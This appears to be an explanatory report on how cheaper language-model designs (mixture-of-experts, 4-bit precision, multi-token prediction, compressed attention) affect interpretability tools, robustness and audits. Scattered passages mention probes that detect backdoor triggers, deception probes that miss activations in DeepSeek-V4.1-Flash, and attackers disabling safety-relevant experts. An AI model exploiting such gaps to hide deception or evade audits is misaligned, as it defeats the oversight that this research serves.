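# What Efficient Language Model Designs Cost in Interpretability, Robustness and Evaluation

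## Four ways to make language models cheaper, and the methods used to inspect them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Training one occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and serving it to users takes more chips for as long as the service runs. Developers reduce these costs in four main ways. They run only part of the network for each token, compute with lower-precision numbers, train the model to predict several tokens at once, and shrink the memory the model keeps of earlier text.

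All four ways of making language models cheaper change the models that safety researchers study. Most methods for inspecting language models were developed on a simpler design, and most safety tests rely on the assumption that the tested model behaves like the one in use. If cheaper designs undermine those methods and tests, developers who are short of chips may release models that are harder to check. The evidence so far is mixed, and understanding it requires some background on how the models work.

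### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A standard layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

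x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Neither step overwrites the old vector, so after the last block the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the output of every block. The model multiplies this final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

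This sum makes transformers fairly easy to inspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, calls this view central to the field because a researcher can split the final vector into terms and ask what each block contributed.

The feed-forward network projects the residual stream into a much wider layer, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and projects the result back. The numbers in that wide layer are called neurons. A dense model uses all of its parameters, or learned numbers, for every token.

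### Mixture-of-experts: running part of the network

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single large feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, the experts. A small learned component, the router, scores every expert for the token at hand and selects the top few. For an input x the layer computes

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The weight is zero for every expert that the router passed over, so the computer never has to run those experts. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the router keeps two. It discards 0.2 and 0.1, divides the surviving scores by their sum, and the output is 0.6 E₁(x) + 0.4 E₃(x).

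Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, define routing sparsity as the fraction of experts active per token, so a sparser model has a smaller fraction. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, runs a quarter of its experts on each token, while the later Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6%.

Using only some of the experts for each token reduces arithmetic but not storage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any given token. The operator still has to store all the experts, because the next token may need any of them.

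Real MoE layers add a couple of refinements. DeepSeek-V3 has some shared experts that run on every token, in addition to those the router selects. It also balances the load across experts, because a router that sends most tokens to a few of them wastes the rest. DeepSeek's engineers add a correction to each expert's score. They lower the correction after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens, and raise it when the expert received too few. The correction affects which experts run but not the weight gᵢ of their output. Because an expert's selection partly reflects load balancing, researchers can easily read too much meaning into it.

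### Low precision: fewer bits per number

Developers traditionally trained neural networks with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Low precision means storing these numbers, or computing with them, in 8 bits or fewer. Four bits allow only sixteen codes. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic* (2026) lists the values of the common 4-bit floating-point format: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Zero uses two codes because it has a positive and a negative version. As in any floating-point format, the gaps between values widen as the numbers get larger.

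Eight magnitudes would be useless on their own. The trick is to give each small block of neighbouring numbers its own scale. In NVFP4, the format that the chip designer NVIDIA presents in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), sixteen numbers share a scale that maps the largest of them onto 6. Take a block whose largest number is 3.0. The scale is 3.0 / 6 = 0.5, and the computer divides each number by 0.5, rounds to the nearest value on the list, and multiplies by 0.5 again when it needs the number back:

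| Original number | Divided by the scale | Nearest 4-bit value | Number after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

So 1.3 becomes 1.5, and 0.1 becomes 0. One large value in the block makes the rounding much coarser. If the block held a 24 instead of the 3.0, the scale would be 4, so 1.3 would become 2.0 and 0.9 would become 0.

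The competing MXFP4 standard uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. According to *What Does 4-Bit Microscaling Cost a Wearable Activity Recognizer?* (2026), the standard's basic recipe rounds the scale down, so a block's largest number can exceed 6, the format's maximum, after scaling and get clipped. For example, a block with a maximum of 3.9 gets the scale 0.5, so 3.9 is scaled to 7.8, clipped to 6 and converted back to 3.0. A scaled number exactly halfway between two values, such as 2.5, rounds to the neighbour whose last bit is zero, here 2. Every implementation must support this rule for halfway numbers, but the standard also permits other conversion recipes, so two compliant systems can round the same model differently.

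Storing the scales raises the average to 4.5 bits per number in NVFP4 and 4.25 in MXFP4. That is still roughly half the memory of an 8-bit format, and NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as 8-bit ones.

A developer can adopt low precision at two points. Post-training quantization rounds the weights or activations of a finished model (activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes). In native low-precision training, the model computes with coarse numbers while it learns, or at least adapts to them before release. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 62.62% for a matching model trained in 8 bits. A model described as 4-bit usually keeps some parts in higher precision. NVIDIA kept about 16% of its model's linear layers in 16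 bits, and also kept attention, the token vectors and the output stage in higher precision. DeepSeek made similar exceptions, including one for the router, when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits.

### Multi-token prediction: training on more than the next word

Ordinary training asks the model, at every position in a text, for the probability of the token that really comes next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the right token 90% pays about 0.1; one that gave it 25% pays about 1.4. Multi-token prediction (MTP) adds penalties for tokens further ahead. With D extra predictions, the total is

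L = L₀ + (λ / D) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_D)

where L₀ is the usual next-token loss, Lₖ is the average loss on the token k places beyond the next one, and λ sets how much the extra predictions count. DeepSeek-V3 computes them with small additional modules in a chain, each of which takes the output of the one before and predicts one place further. An earlier version of the idea attached several independent output heads to the model and ran them in parallel.

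DeepSeek gives two reasons for the extra loss. It provides more training signal at each position, so the model may learn more from the same data. It may also lead the model to prepare its internal representations for tokens further ahead. If the second reason holds, it matters to anyone who wants to interpret those representations.

The time saved during generation comes from a separate technique, speculative decoding. A model normally needs one full pass through all its layers for each new token, and on modern chips much of that time goes into fetching weights from memory. Checking several tokens in one pass therefore takes little more time than producing one. In speculative decoding, a fast drafter predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. DeepSeek notes that a developer can discard the MTP modules after training or reuse them as the drafter.

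The main model checks the drafted tokens in a single pass, computing its own probabilities at each position. If the system always outputs the most likely token, it keeps the draft up to the first disagreement, replaces that token with the main model's choice, and drops the rest. If it samples at random, it compares the probability p that the main model gives a drafted token with the probability q that the drafter gave it, and keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the main model did, in proportion to p − q. Each token is then output with probability min(p, q) from accepted drafts plus max(p − q, 0) from replacements, which add up to exactly p. In exact arithmetic, the output therefore has the same distribution as the main model's own, but is produced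 faster. Systems that relax the test to accept more drafted tokens lose that guarantee.

Training with MTP and drafting with MTP are therefore different interventions, because the training loss changes the main model's weights and drafting does not. A developer can get the speedup without the training objective. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek dropped the MTP module from the main phase of training and trained a separate drafter afterwards.

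### The KV cache, and attention that stores less

An attention block consists of several heads that work side by side. For each token, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token with query q, the head compares q with the key kⱼ of every token so far, including the current one, and turns the results into weights:

aⱼ = softmax(q · kⱼ / √d)

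Here d is the dimension of the vectors. The head then adds up the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight aⱼ, applies a final projection, and writes the result to the residual stream. Roughly, the keys determine where the head reads, and the values determine what it copies from there.

Once the model has computed the key and value of a token, they do not change as the text goes on. Computing them afresh for each new token would be wasteful, so the system stores them. This store is the KV cache. Its size is

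2 × layers × heads × d × bytes per number × tokens

and the last factor is the trouble, because the other ones are fixed and the text keeps getting longer. A model with 40 layers, 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers stores about 655 kilobytes per token. A 100,000-token session, which is ordinary for a software agent working through a code base, fills 65 gigabytes, and that is for a single user. The model also has to read the cache again for every token it generates.

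Attention compression covers any design that shrinks the cache or the number of entries that attention reads. A model can store a shorter vector from which it rebuilds keys and values, share one cache among several layers, or read only selected entries. Hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. DeepSeek puts the part of the cache that spans the whole text at 890 bytes per token in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 437 times less than in its first model. For a million tokens, that part takes up 0.9 gigabytes instead of nearly 390.

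The four designs can be freely combined. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses all four. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, stores its routed experts in 4 bits, trains with MTP, and needs a tenth of the KV cache of a recent predecessor at a length of one million tokens. DeepSeek also widened the residual stream into several parallel copies that are mixed between layers by a learned matrix, so the old vector no longer passes upward unchanged. Efficiency is not the main reason for this change, but anyone inspecting the model has to account for it too.

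### How researchers look inside

Inspecting single neurons works for some neurons, called monosemantic, that respond to one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them as nearly perpendicular directions that share neurons. Most of the methods below are ways to extract useful information despite this overlap.

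**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which linear probes ranked prompts that would set off a hidden backdoor above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. Success does not show that the model uses the information, and a flexible enough probe can succeed on noise, so careful researchers also train the probe on random labels and report the difference in performance. Herbst and colleagues use a variant called k-sparse probing, in which the classifier uses only k neurons, so success with k = 1 means that a single neuron carries the concept.

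The **logit lens** multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model stopped there. The output is a ranking of tokens that shows which prediction is forming. The method relies on middle layers using the same format as the last one, which is often only roughly true. The tuned lens is a refinement that adds a separate learned correction for each layer.

**Direct logit attribution** applies the same projection to the output of one component, such as an attention head or an expert, to estimate how much that component raised or lowered a particular token's logit. Since the residual stream is a sum, the contributions approximately add up, and researchers can compare them. The sum is not exact because the final rescaling step is not linear.

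**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) address superposition directly. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, typically several times as many as h has dimensions. Its standard training loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction and zⱼ is the strength of dictionary entry j. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most entries at zero. With luck, each entry, or feature, stands for one concept. Luck is needed: in a badly tuned SAE, between a tenth and a half of the features never fire.

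**Transcoders** resemble SAEs, but an SAE reconstructs a vector from itself, while a transcoder uses a few active features to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input. It therefore describes what the network does as well as what it contains. In cross-layer transcoders, a feature can also write to all later layers, and researchers use them to draw graphs of how one feature leads to another. The approximation is rough enough that when researchers replaced every feed-forward network in an 18-layer model with these transcoders, the top predicted token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts.

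**Activation patching** tests whether an internal activation causally affects a model's answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, say one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy, copies an activation from the Italy run into the France run, and measures how far the answer shifts from Paris toward Rome. A large shift means that the activation matters for the answer. If the answer doesn't shift, the activation may still matter, because another part of the network may compensate for the change.

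**Attention patterns** are the weights aⱼ laid out as a grid that shows how strongly each token attends to each earlier one. They have revealed some mechanisms, such as the "induction head", which on the text A B C A B puts its weight on the C and so helps the model predict C next. Researchers have argued for years over how far such a grid explains a model's behaviour, since it shows which tokens a head attends to but not what the head does with the information.

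### Three costs, and what an audit takes

Efficient designs raise three different concerns. The first is that a model could become harder to interpret, meaning that a researcher with full access and the same methods learns less than from a comparable ordinary model. For example, probes may lose accuracy or SAE reconstructions may get worse. The second is that the model could become easier to attack, meaning that an adversary needs less effort to get past its safety training, whether through prompts or by tampering with the weights. The third is that the model could become harder to evaluate reliably, meaning that a test score is less informative about the system people use, because results vary from run to run or because the tested and deployed versions differ. NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit training is a mild example of such a difference. NVIDIA measured the accuracy of both models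 in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a sensible way to compare two training recipes but doesn't measure the 4-bit model that a user might run.

Effects on interpretability, robustness and evaluation need separate evidence because a design can worsen one without changing another, or improve one while worsening another. Rounding a model's numbers to lower precision could leave every neuron as easy to interpret as before and still change the answer to one prompt in fifty. A researcher might learn from a router which experts handle dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights could use the same information to switch those experts off.

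The complaint that a model is "harder to audit" is broader still. An audit is an examination of a model, by its maker or an outsider, meant to support a claim about the model's behaviour. Its difficulty depends on the architecture, who does the audit, and what they have to work with.

Every method listed above needs access to the model's activations, and activation patching also needs permission to change them. An outsider who can only send prompts to a company's service can run only behavioural tests. These are fast and inexpensive to run, but as Barez and colleagues point out, they can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. An MoE model with public weights may therefore be easier to audit than a dense model with private weights, even if the MoE design is harder to interpret. DeepSeek has published the weights of all three models mentioned here.

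How easily a model can be inspected also depends on the available tools. Training a good dictionary takes skill and patience, so many researchers use ready-made ones. The public collections that Barez and colleagues name cover Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, all of them dense models. A model can be hard to audit simply because nobody has written the software for it yet, and that can change within a year.

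Cost is a more persistent obstacle. Training one set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, a model of modest size, took about 3,844 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H100s. The number of parameters in such a set grows with the square of the model's width and almost with the square of its depth, so doubling both makes the set about fifteen times larger. Loading a big model is also expensive, because 1.6 trillion parameters fill about 800 gigabytes at half a byte each, however few of them the model uses per token. The reduction in computation per token that makes MoE attractive to a developer with millions of users saves little for an auditor who needs to run the model a few thousand times.

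The evidence varies in kind and strength. Arguments from a design's structure identify which of a method's assumptions it breaks, but not how much that matters in practice. Measurements inside finished models show what happens in them without isolating the cause. Controlled training runs and before-and-after comparisons get closer to the cause, and repeated runs show how noisy the results are. Records of released models show which designs developers with more or less computing power have chosen.

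## Arguments from structure: which assumptions of inspection methods the designs break

Some of a design's effects on inspection methods follow from its equations alone. Every method assumes something about the network, for example that its output changes smoothly or that each earlier token has its own entry in the KV cache. The equations are enough to check whether a design breaks such an assumption. This kind of argument is most useful for expert routing and attention compression, because they change the network's layout much more than low precision and multi-token prediction do.

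### Top-k selection and the limits of gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each activation tested, which is impractical for all the activations in a large model. Researchers therefore often use a faster estimate called attribution patching. They compute the derivative of the answer's logit with respect to every activation in one backward pass, then multiply each derivative by the change a patch would make to that activation. The estimate is good as long as the logit responds roughly in proportion to the change.

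In an MoE layer, a derivative may give a poor estimate of the effect of patching an activation. Suppose a layer has two experts, runs only the one with the higher score, and multiplies its output by that score. Before this scaling, expert 1's output would raise the logit of "yes" by 2, and expert 2's would lower it by 1. Expert 1 scores 1.02 and expert 2 scores 1.00, so expert 1 runs and the layer adds 1.02 × 2 = 2.04 to the logit. A researcher then patches an earlier activation, and the only effect on this layer is to lower expert 1's score by 0.03. The estimate from the derivative is a drop of 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. But expert 1's score is now 0.99, so expert 2 runs instead and the layer adds 1.00 × (−1) = −1. The logit drops by 3.04, about fifty times the estimate. If the layer rescales the surviving scores to add up to one, the single winner always has weight 1, and the estimate is zero.

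Real layers usually run several experts, and a small change typically swaps only the one with the lowest weight, so the jump shrinks with that weight. Gradients still miss the swap, however, and this also affects training. *ProbMoE* (2026) explains that the usual gradients pass only through the weights of the selected experts and treat the selection itself as fixed.

A derivative exists at almost every input, so the software returns a number without any warning. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out where the jumps lie. The router divides the space of inputs into regions that each use a fixed set of experts, and the output is smooth inside a region and jumps at its boundaries. The boundaries themselves have zero volume, but the inputs close to them do not. Nearly all of that nearby volume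 belongs to ties between just two experts, as in the example above. The same analysis treats a disturbance of the input as random drift. If r is the distance to the nearest boundary, measured in units of the noise, the probability of having crossed a boundary by time t is at least

2 × (1 − Φ(r / √t))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once the typical size of the noise equals the distance, this comes to 32%. The theorem describes a single layer, though, and it doesn't reveal how close to a boundary the activations of a trained model usually are.

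An obvious remedy is to take derivatives at more points between the original and the patched state. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, prove that this cannot close the gap. Let f(t) be the logit difference of interest as the patch goes from absent (t = 0) to complete (t = 1). Then

f(1) − f(0) = ∫ f′(t) dt + Σ jumps

and extra samples improve only the estimate of the integral. The sum of the jumps stays outside it, unless they happen to cancel.

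Xu and colleagues forced expert swaps at two or three layers of two recent open MoE models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, and measured how the preference between two answers shifted. On Qwen the average shift was 0.108 logits, and a five-step estimate using first and second derivatives was off by 0.055, or about half. Using twenty steps was no more accurate. When the researchers made the later layers keep their original experts, the error fell to 0.00025, although the shifts kept 91% of their size. Results on Gemma were similar. The derivatives therefore captured nearly everything except the effect of later layers changing experts. The swaps were forced at the last token of multiple-choice questions, so they may produce more rerouting than a gentler patch would.

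Xu and colleagues also built a correction that simulates the later selections. It cut the error by at least 60% on Qwen and by 22% to 47% on Gemma, but it currently takes more compute than running the intervention.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found the same weakness in Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For a smooth model, the scores should add up to the change in output between the two inputs. On OLMoE-1B-7B, a small MoE model, the median shortfall was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. With the experts frozen, it fell steadily from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200.

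Still, the scores were useful. Nguyen deleted input tokens in the order of their scores, and this beat random orders for 91% of the predicted tokens. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.78 between gradient scores and fully measured effects in two ordinary MoE models. So gradients may be good enough to decide what to examine first, but a near-zero score is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. On Qwen, the five-step estimate found only 63% of the five most influential of 32 expert combinations.

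Gradients can also be used to attribute changes in the routing margin, which is an expert's score minus the score it has to beat, as *RouterInterp* (2026) does. In the worked example, the margin is 0.02 and the patch lowers it by 0.03, so a first-order estimate gives −0.01 and correctly predicts the swap, though not how the swap affects the answer.

Some MoE layers avoid the difficulty. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model whose first few layers use hash routing, in which a fixed function of the token's identity determines the experts. Editing an activation in these layers cannot change which experts are selected, though replacing the token can.

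### Latent attention: one small vector per token

Attention compression raises other difficulties because methods for studying attention rely on the contents of the KV cache. A standard head keeps a separate key and value for each earlier token, so researchers can study which tokens it attends to separately from what it copies from them. Zhang and colleagues call the two parts the QK unit (the product of the query and key matrices) and the OV unit (the product of the value and output matrices).

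Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, keeps this split. For each earlier token j the model stores one short vector

cⱼ = W_down hⱼ

where hⱼ is the attention block's input at that token. Each head i then rebuilds its own key and value from the stored vector:

kⱼ = W_K,i cⱼ  and  vⱼ = W_V,i cⱼ

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model also stores a small key, shared by all heads, that carries the token's position. Each head combines both keys into one score per token and applies the usual softmax, so there is still one attention weight for every pair of tokens. A researcher can still form the QK and OV units for the main part of the key by replacing the old key matrix with W_K,i W_down and the old value matrix with W_V,i W_down. The positional part of the score needs separate treatment.

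An edit to the cache has a different meaning in this design, because replacing cⱼ alters the keys and values of all the heads at once. To test one head's value alone, a researcher has to intervene after the head has rebuilt it. The stored vector is also a new object to study, and *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes itself as the first interpretability study of this design.

### Selecting tokens, then merging them

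DeepSeek-V3.2 kept latent attention and added a selection step. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the indexer scores every earlier token against the current one, and the attention heads read only the highest-scoring tokens. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that the indexer selects 2,048 tokens. Each attention weight still refers to a single token, but a zero can now mean either that the head gave the token no weight or that the indexer did not select it.

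The selection is another top-k step, and gradients miss more here than they do with experts. A router's score also sets the weight of the expert's output, so a derivative can capture some of its effect. An index score is used only to rank the tokens, so the derivative of the output with respect to it is zero everywhere except at ties, where it doesn't exist. Developers have to work around this in training too, and *IndexCache* describes how they train the indexer separately to imitate the model's own attention distribution. If the imitation is good, the heads should barely attend to the tokens near the cut-off, and swapping one for another should change little. The jumps that gradients miss are therefore probably smaller than they are with experts.

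The selections are easy to look at. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) plots a similar indexer's selections as black-and-white grids. In a test where the answer was on one line of a long prompt, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens on that line, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. Such a grid shows which tokens the heads could attend to, but the attention weights are needed to see which ones they did.

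DeepSeek-V4 goes further and merges tokens before it selects anything. Its Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) works as follows:

1. The model computes a candidate vector cⱼ for each token, along with a set of merging weights.
2. It combines the tokens into one entry per block of m tokens. Each entry also draws on the previous block, so it mixes 2m tokens, and each token contributes to two neighbouring entries.
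3. An indexer scores the entries against the current token and keeps the best k.
4. All heads attend to the selected entries, and each entry serves as both key and value.
5. The heads also read a window of the most recent tokens, which the model leaves unmerged.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) alternates with CSA. It merges much longer blocks without overlap and skips the selection, so every head can read every entry. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (Liu and Li, 2026) calls the CSA path C4 and the HCA path C128, for 4 and 128 tokens per entry.

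Outside the recent window, such a model attends to entries that each mix a block of eight tokens. If an induction head has to find the C in an earlier A B C, a researcher can't tell from the attention pattern whether the head used the B, the C or a neighbouring token in the same block.

Part of the detail is recoverable, because merging is a weighted sum. Leaving aside the overlap, which adds a second term of the same form, entry s is

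C_s = Σ S_s,j ⊙ cⱼ

where ⊙ means that each dimension of the vector has its own weight. If a head gives the entry the attention weight a_s, then token j contributes a_s S_s,j ⊙ cⱼ to the head's output, as long as the researcher holds the model's rescaling of the entry fixed. Take an attention weight of 0.6 and a token with a merging weight of 0.7 in one dimension and 0.1 in another. The token's effective weight is 0.42 in the first dimension and 0.06 in the second. The familiar grid with one number per pair of tokens no longer exists, and anyone who wants one has to choose a way of averaging over dimensions.

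Patching also becomes more awkward. Liu and Li point out that latent attention keeps roughly one cache entry per position, whereas each DeepSeek-V4 entry depends on a whole stretch of text. A researcher who wants to edit one distant token must do it before the model merges that stretch into an entry, and the edit may change the neighbouring tokens' weights in the entry. Prompt pairs need more care, because if a word in one prompt takes an extra token, the block boundaries shift in everything that follows. And because the same entry is both key and value, replacing it changes where the heads attend as well as what they copy, unless the researcher separates the two roles by hand.

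DeepSeek-V4 may make attention patterns easier to read by giving each head a learned "sink" that absorbs unused weight. In many models, when a head has no useful contribution to make, it puts its weight on the first token, which then looks important without carrying any content. With the sink, a head's weights on real text can add up to almost zero.

### Sharing entries across layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash replaces both mechanisms with CSA2, which drops the overlap between blocks and shares entries across layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three types of layer. A layer in Full mode builds its own entries and runs its own indexer. A layer in Reindex mode uses an earlier layer's entries but selects from them anew, and one in Reuse mode reuses the selection too. Every layer still computes its own queries and its own keys and values for recent tokens. Because layers share entries, a patch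 to a shared entry affects several layers together, and finding out which of them matters requires patching each layer's reading of the entry separately.

The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their long-range entries from the residual stream after layer 20. A head in layer 31 can therefore read what layer 30 wrote only within the recent window, whereas in an ordinary transformer it could read this at any earlier position. Anything layer 30 computes at a more distant token can reach the current one only through a series of steps, each no longer than the window.

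This makes circuit tracing easier in one respect, because it removes many possible paths. But methods carried over from other models can fail. When the deployed system processes a prompt, it skips the upper half of its layers for all but the last stretch of tokens. A probe for signs of deception at layer 30 therefore has no activations to read on most of the prompt, and would have to move to layer 20 or below. An auditor could run the upper layers on those tokens anyway, but would then be studying activations that the deployed system never computes.

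While the model generates text, the first indexer in the upper half scans the whole context and picks a pool of candidate positions, for example 16,384, and the later indexers choose only from that pool. If a passage is missing from the pool, an auditor can rule out unusually firmly that any upper layer reads its entries directly at that step. The information may still arrive indirectly if a lower layer has already copied it elsewhere.

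### Gated linear attention and its implicit weights

Hybrid models do away with separate entries in most of their layers. Qwen3.5, for instance, uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). The layer's running summary is a matrix. In the notation of ordinary attention, close to that of *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a simple gated version updates its matrix M and computes its output o like this:

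M_t = α_t M_t−1 + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = M_t q_t

The gate α_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory survives. There is no softmax and no list of weights, so at first sight there is no attention pattern to plot. But the recurrence can be written out. After three tokens, the memory is

M₃ = α₃α₂ v₁k₁ᵀ + α₃ v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ

and multiplying by the query turns each term into a number times a value. In general,

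o_t = Σ w_t,j vⱼ  with  w_t,j = (αⱼ₊₁ × … × α_t)(kⱼ · q_t)

so w_t,j plays the part of an attention weight. Suppose α₂ is 0.5, α₃ is 0.8, and the third token's query has products of 2, 1 and −0.5 with the three keys. The weights are then 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8 for the first token, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the second, and −0.5 for the third. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not add up to one.

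Gated DeltaNet adds a correction. Before it writes a new value, it looks up what the memory already holds under the current key and writes only the difference, scaled by a second gate β. Each factor αᵢ in the product then becomes a matrix, αᵢ(I − βᵢkᵢkᵢᵀ), and the weight becomes

w_t,j = βⱼ kⱼᵀ Aⱼ₊₁ … A_t q_t

with Aᵢ standing for that matrix. This is still one number per pair of tokens. If a later token has the same key, of length one, and β = 1, it wipes out the earlier token's weight completely.

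*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) introduced this way of reading Mamba, an earlier recurrent design, but covered only the core of the layer. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Zimerman, Ali and Wolf, 2024) extended it to the surrounding gates, convolutions and nonlinear functions, and to two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. It rewrites each nonlinear function as the input times a factor, and treats that factor as a constant for a given text.

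That makes the weights exact for one text, but they do not show what would happen if the text changed. In the example above, the second token's gate halved the weight of the first token, but the second token's weight does not reflect this. A token can erase the whole memory and get no weight. To include such effects, researchers must also follow the gates. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this by passing contributions backward through every memory update, including both gates.

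Removing a single token is even harder in a recurrent layer. A researcher can delete token 500's entry from a KV cache and continue, but in a recurrent layer the token is one term in a sum that later updates have already modified, so the researcher must rerun the layer from that point.

The conclusions for each design follow. They do not cover the parallel residual streams in DeepSeek's V4 models, which complicate the logit lens for a separate reason.

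| Design | Fails | Needs adapting | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k experts | Gradient estimates across a change of expert | Transcoders, since a smooth function can't match a jump | Activation patching, probes, logit lens, attention patterns |
| Latent attention | None of the main methods | Patching of cached keys and values | Attention patterns, probes, logit lens |
| Selection by an indexer | Gradient attribution to index scores | Attention patterns, which need the selection grid beside them | Probes, logit lens |
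| Merged entries (CSA, HCA) | Grids with one weight per pair of distant tokens | Patching of single tokens, the QK and OV split | Probes, logit lens, patterns over recent tokens |
| Shared entries and a middle-layer source (V4.1-Flash) | Upper-layer probes on most of the prompt | Layer-by-layer patching of distant tokens | Lower-layer probes, patterns over recent tokens |
| Gated linear attention | Deleting one token from memory | Attention patterns, through the unrolled weights | Probes, logit lens, direct logit attribution |

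### How far such arguments go

The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) tries to quantify such comparisons by rating 21 attention methods and alternatives to attention from 1 to 10 on efficiency, expressiveness (how well a method can represent relations between tokens) and interpretability. It concludes that none reaches the best observed level on all three. In these ratings, higher efficiency does not always come with lower interpretability. Longformer, which mostly restricts each token to a local window, scores higher than standard attention on both efficiency (8 versus 4) and interpretability (7 versus 6). Mamba scores higher than standard attention on efficiency (10) but lower on interpretability (5).

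These numbers are weak evidence. Singh was the only rater, and the interpretability scores run only from 5 to 8. When Singh randomly shifted all the scores by up to one point, the average method moved by more than one place in the overall ranking in about two thirds of the trials. More importantly, the survey acknowledges that the interpretability score mainly reflects which tools and theories exist for a design. Mamba-2 scores a point higher than Mamba partly because theorists have found a formal link between Mamba-2 and attention. The survey does not score latent attention, for lack of data, and the panel does not include CSA or HCA.

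The main limitation, which a better rubric would not remove, is that equations describe only what a network can do, and its actual behaviour depends on training. CSA can blend eight tokens into one entry, but a trained model might give nearly all the merging weight to a single token, which would make the block grid almost as informative as the old one. A router may score two experts almost equally for every token, or it may score one clearly higher nearly every time. The gates of a recurrent layer may wipe its memory every few words or hardly ever. Researchers can only find out by measuring what happens inside trained models.

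## Measurements inside trained mixture-of-experts models

The experts in a trained model may be easier to understand than the dense feed-forward networks they replace. Each expert receives only part of the text, so it may have fewer concepts to represent and less need for superposition. Researchers have looked for this effect in both toy and released models. Their results seem to contradict each other, partly because some researchers measured the neurons inside an expert, while others measured the inputs the router sends to it or what it adds to the residual stream.

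### Less superposition in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features and then restore it. Each feature is zero most of the time. The dense network compresses all features through one small layer, while the MoE version has a router that chooses among several smaller layers. If three features share two dimensions, the network can place them 120 degrees apart, so each active feature also registers as −0.5 on the other two. They measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, which is 1.5 in this example.

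With 100 features and 20 dimensions, the dense network had the most features per dimension. Dividing the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts reduced the number of features per dimension each time, toward one. If the router picks a single expert per input, features that belong to different experts cannot interfere with each other.

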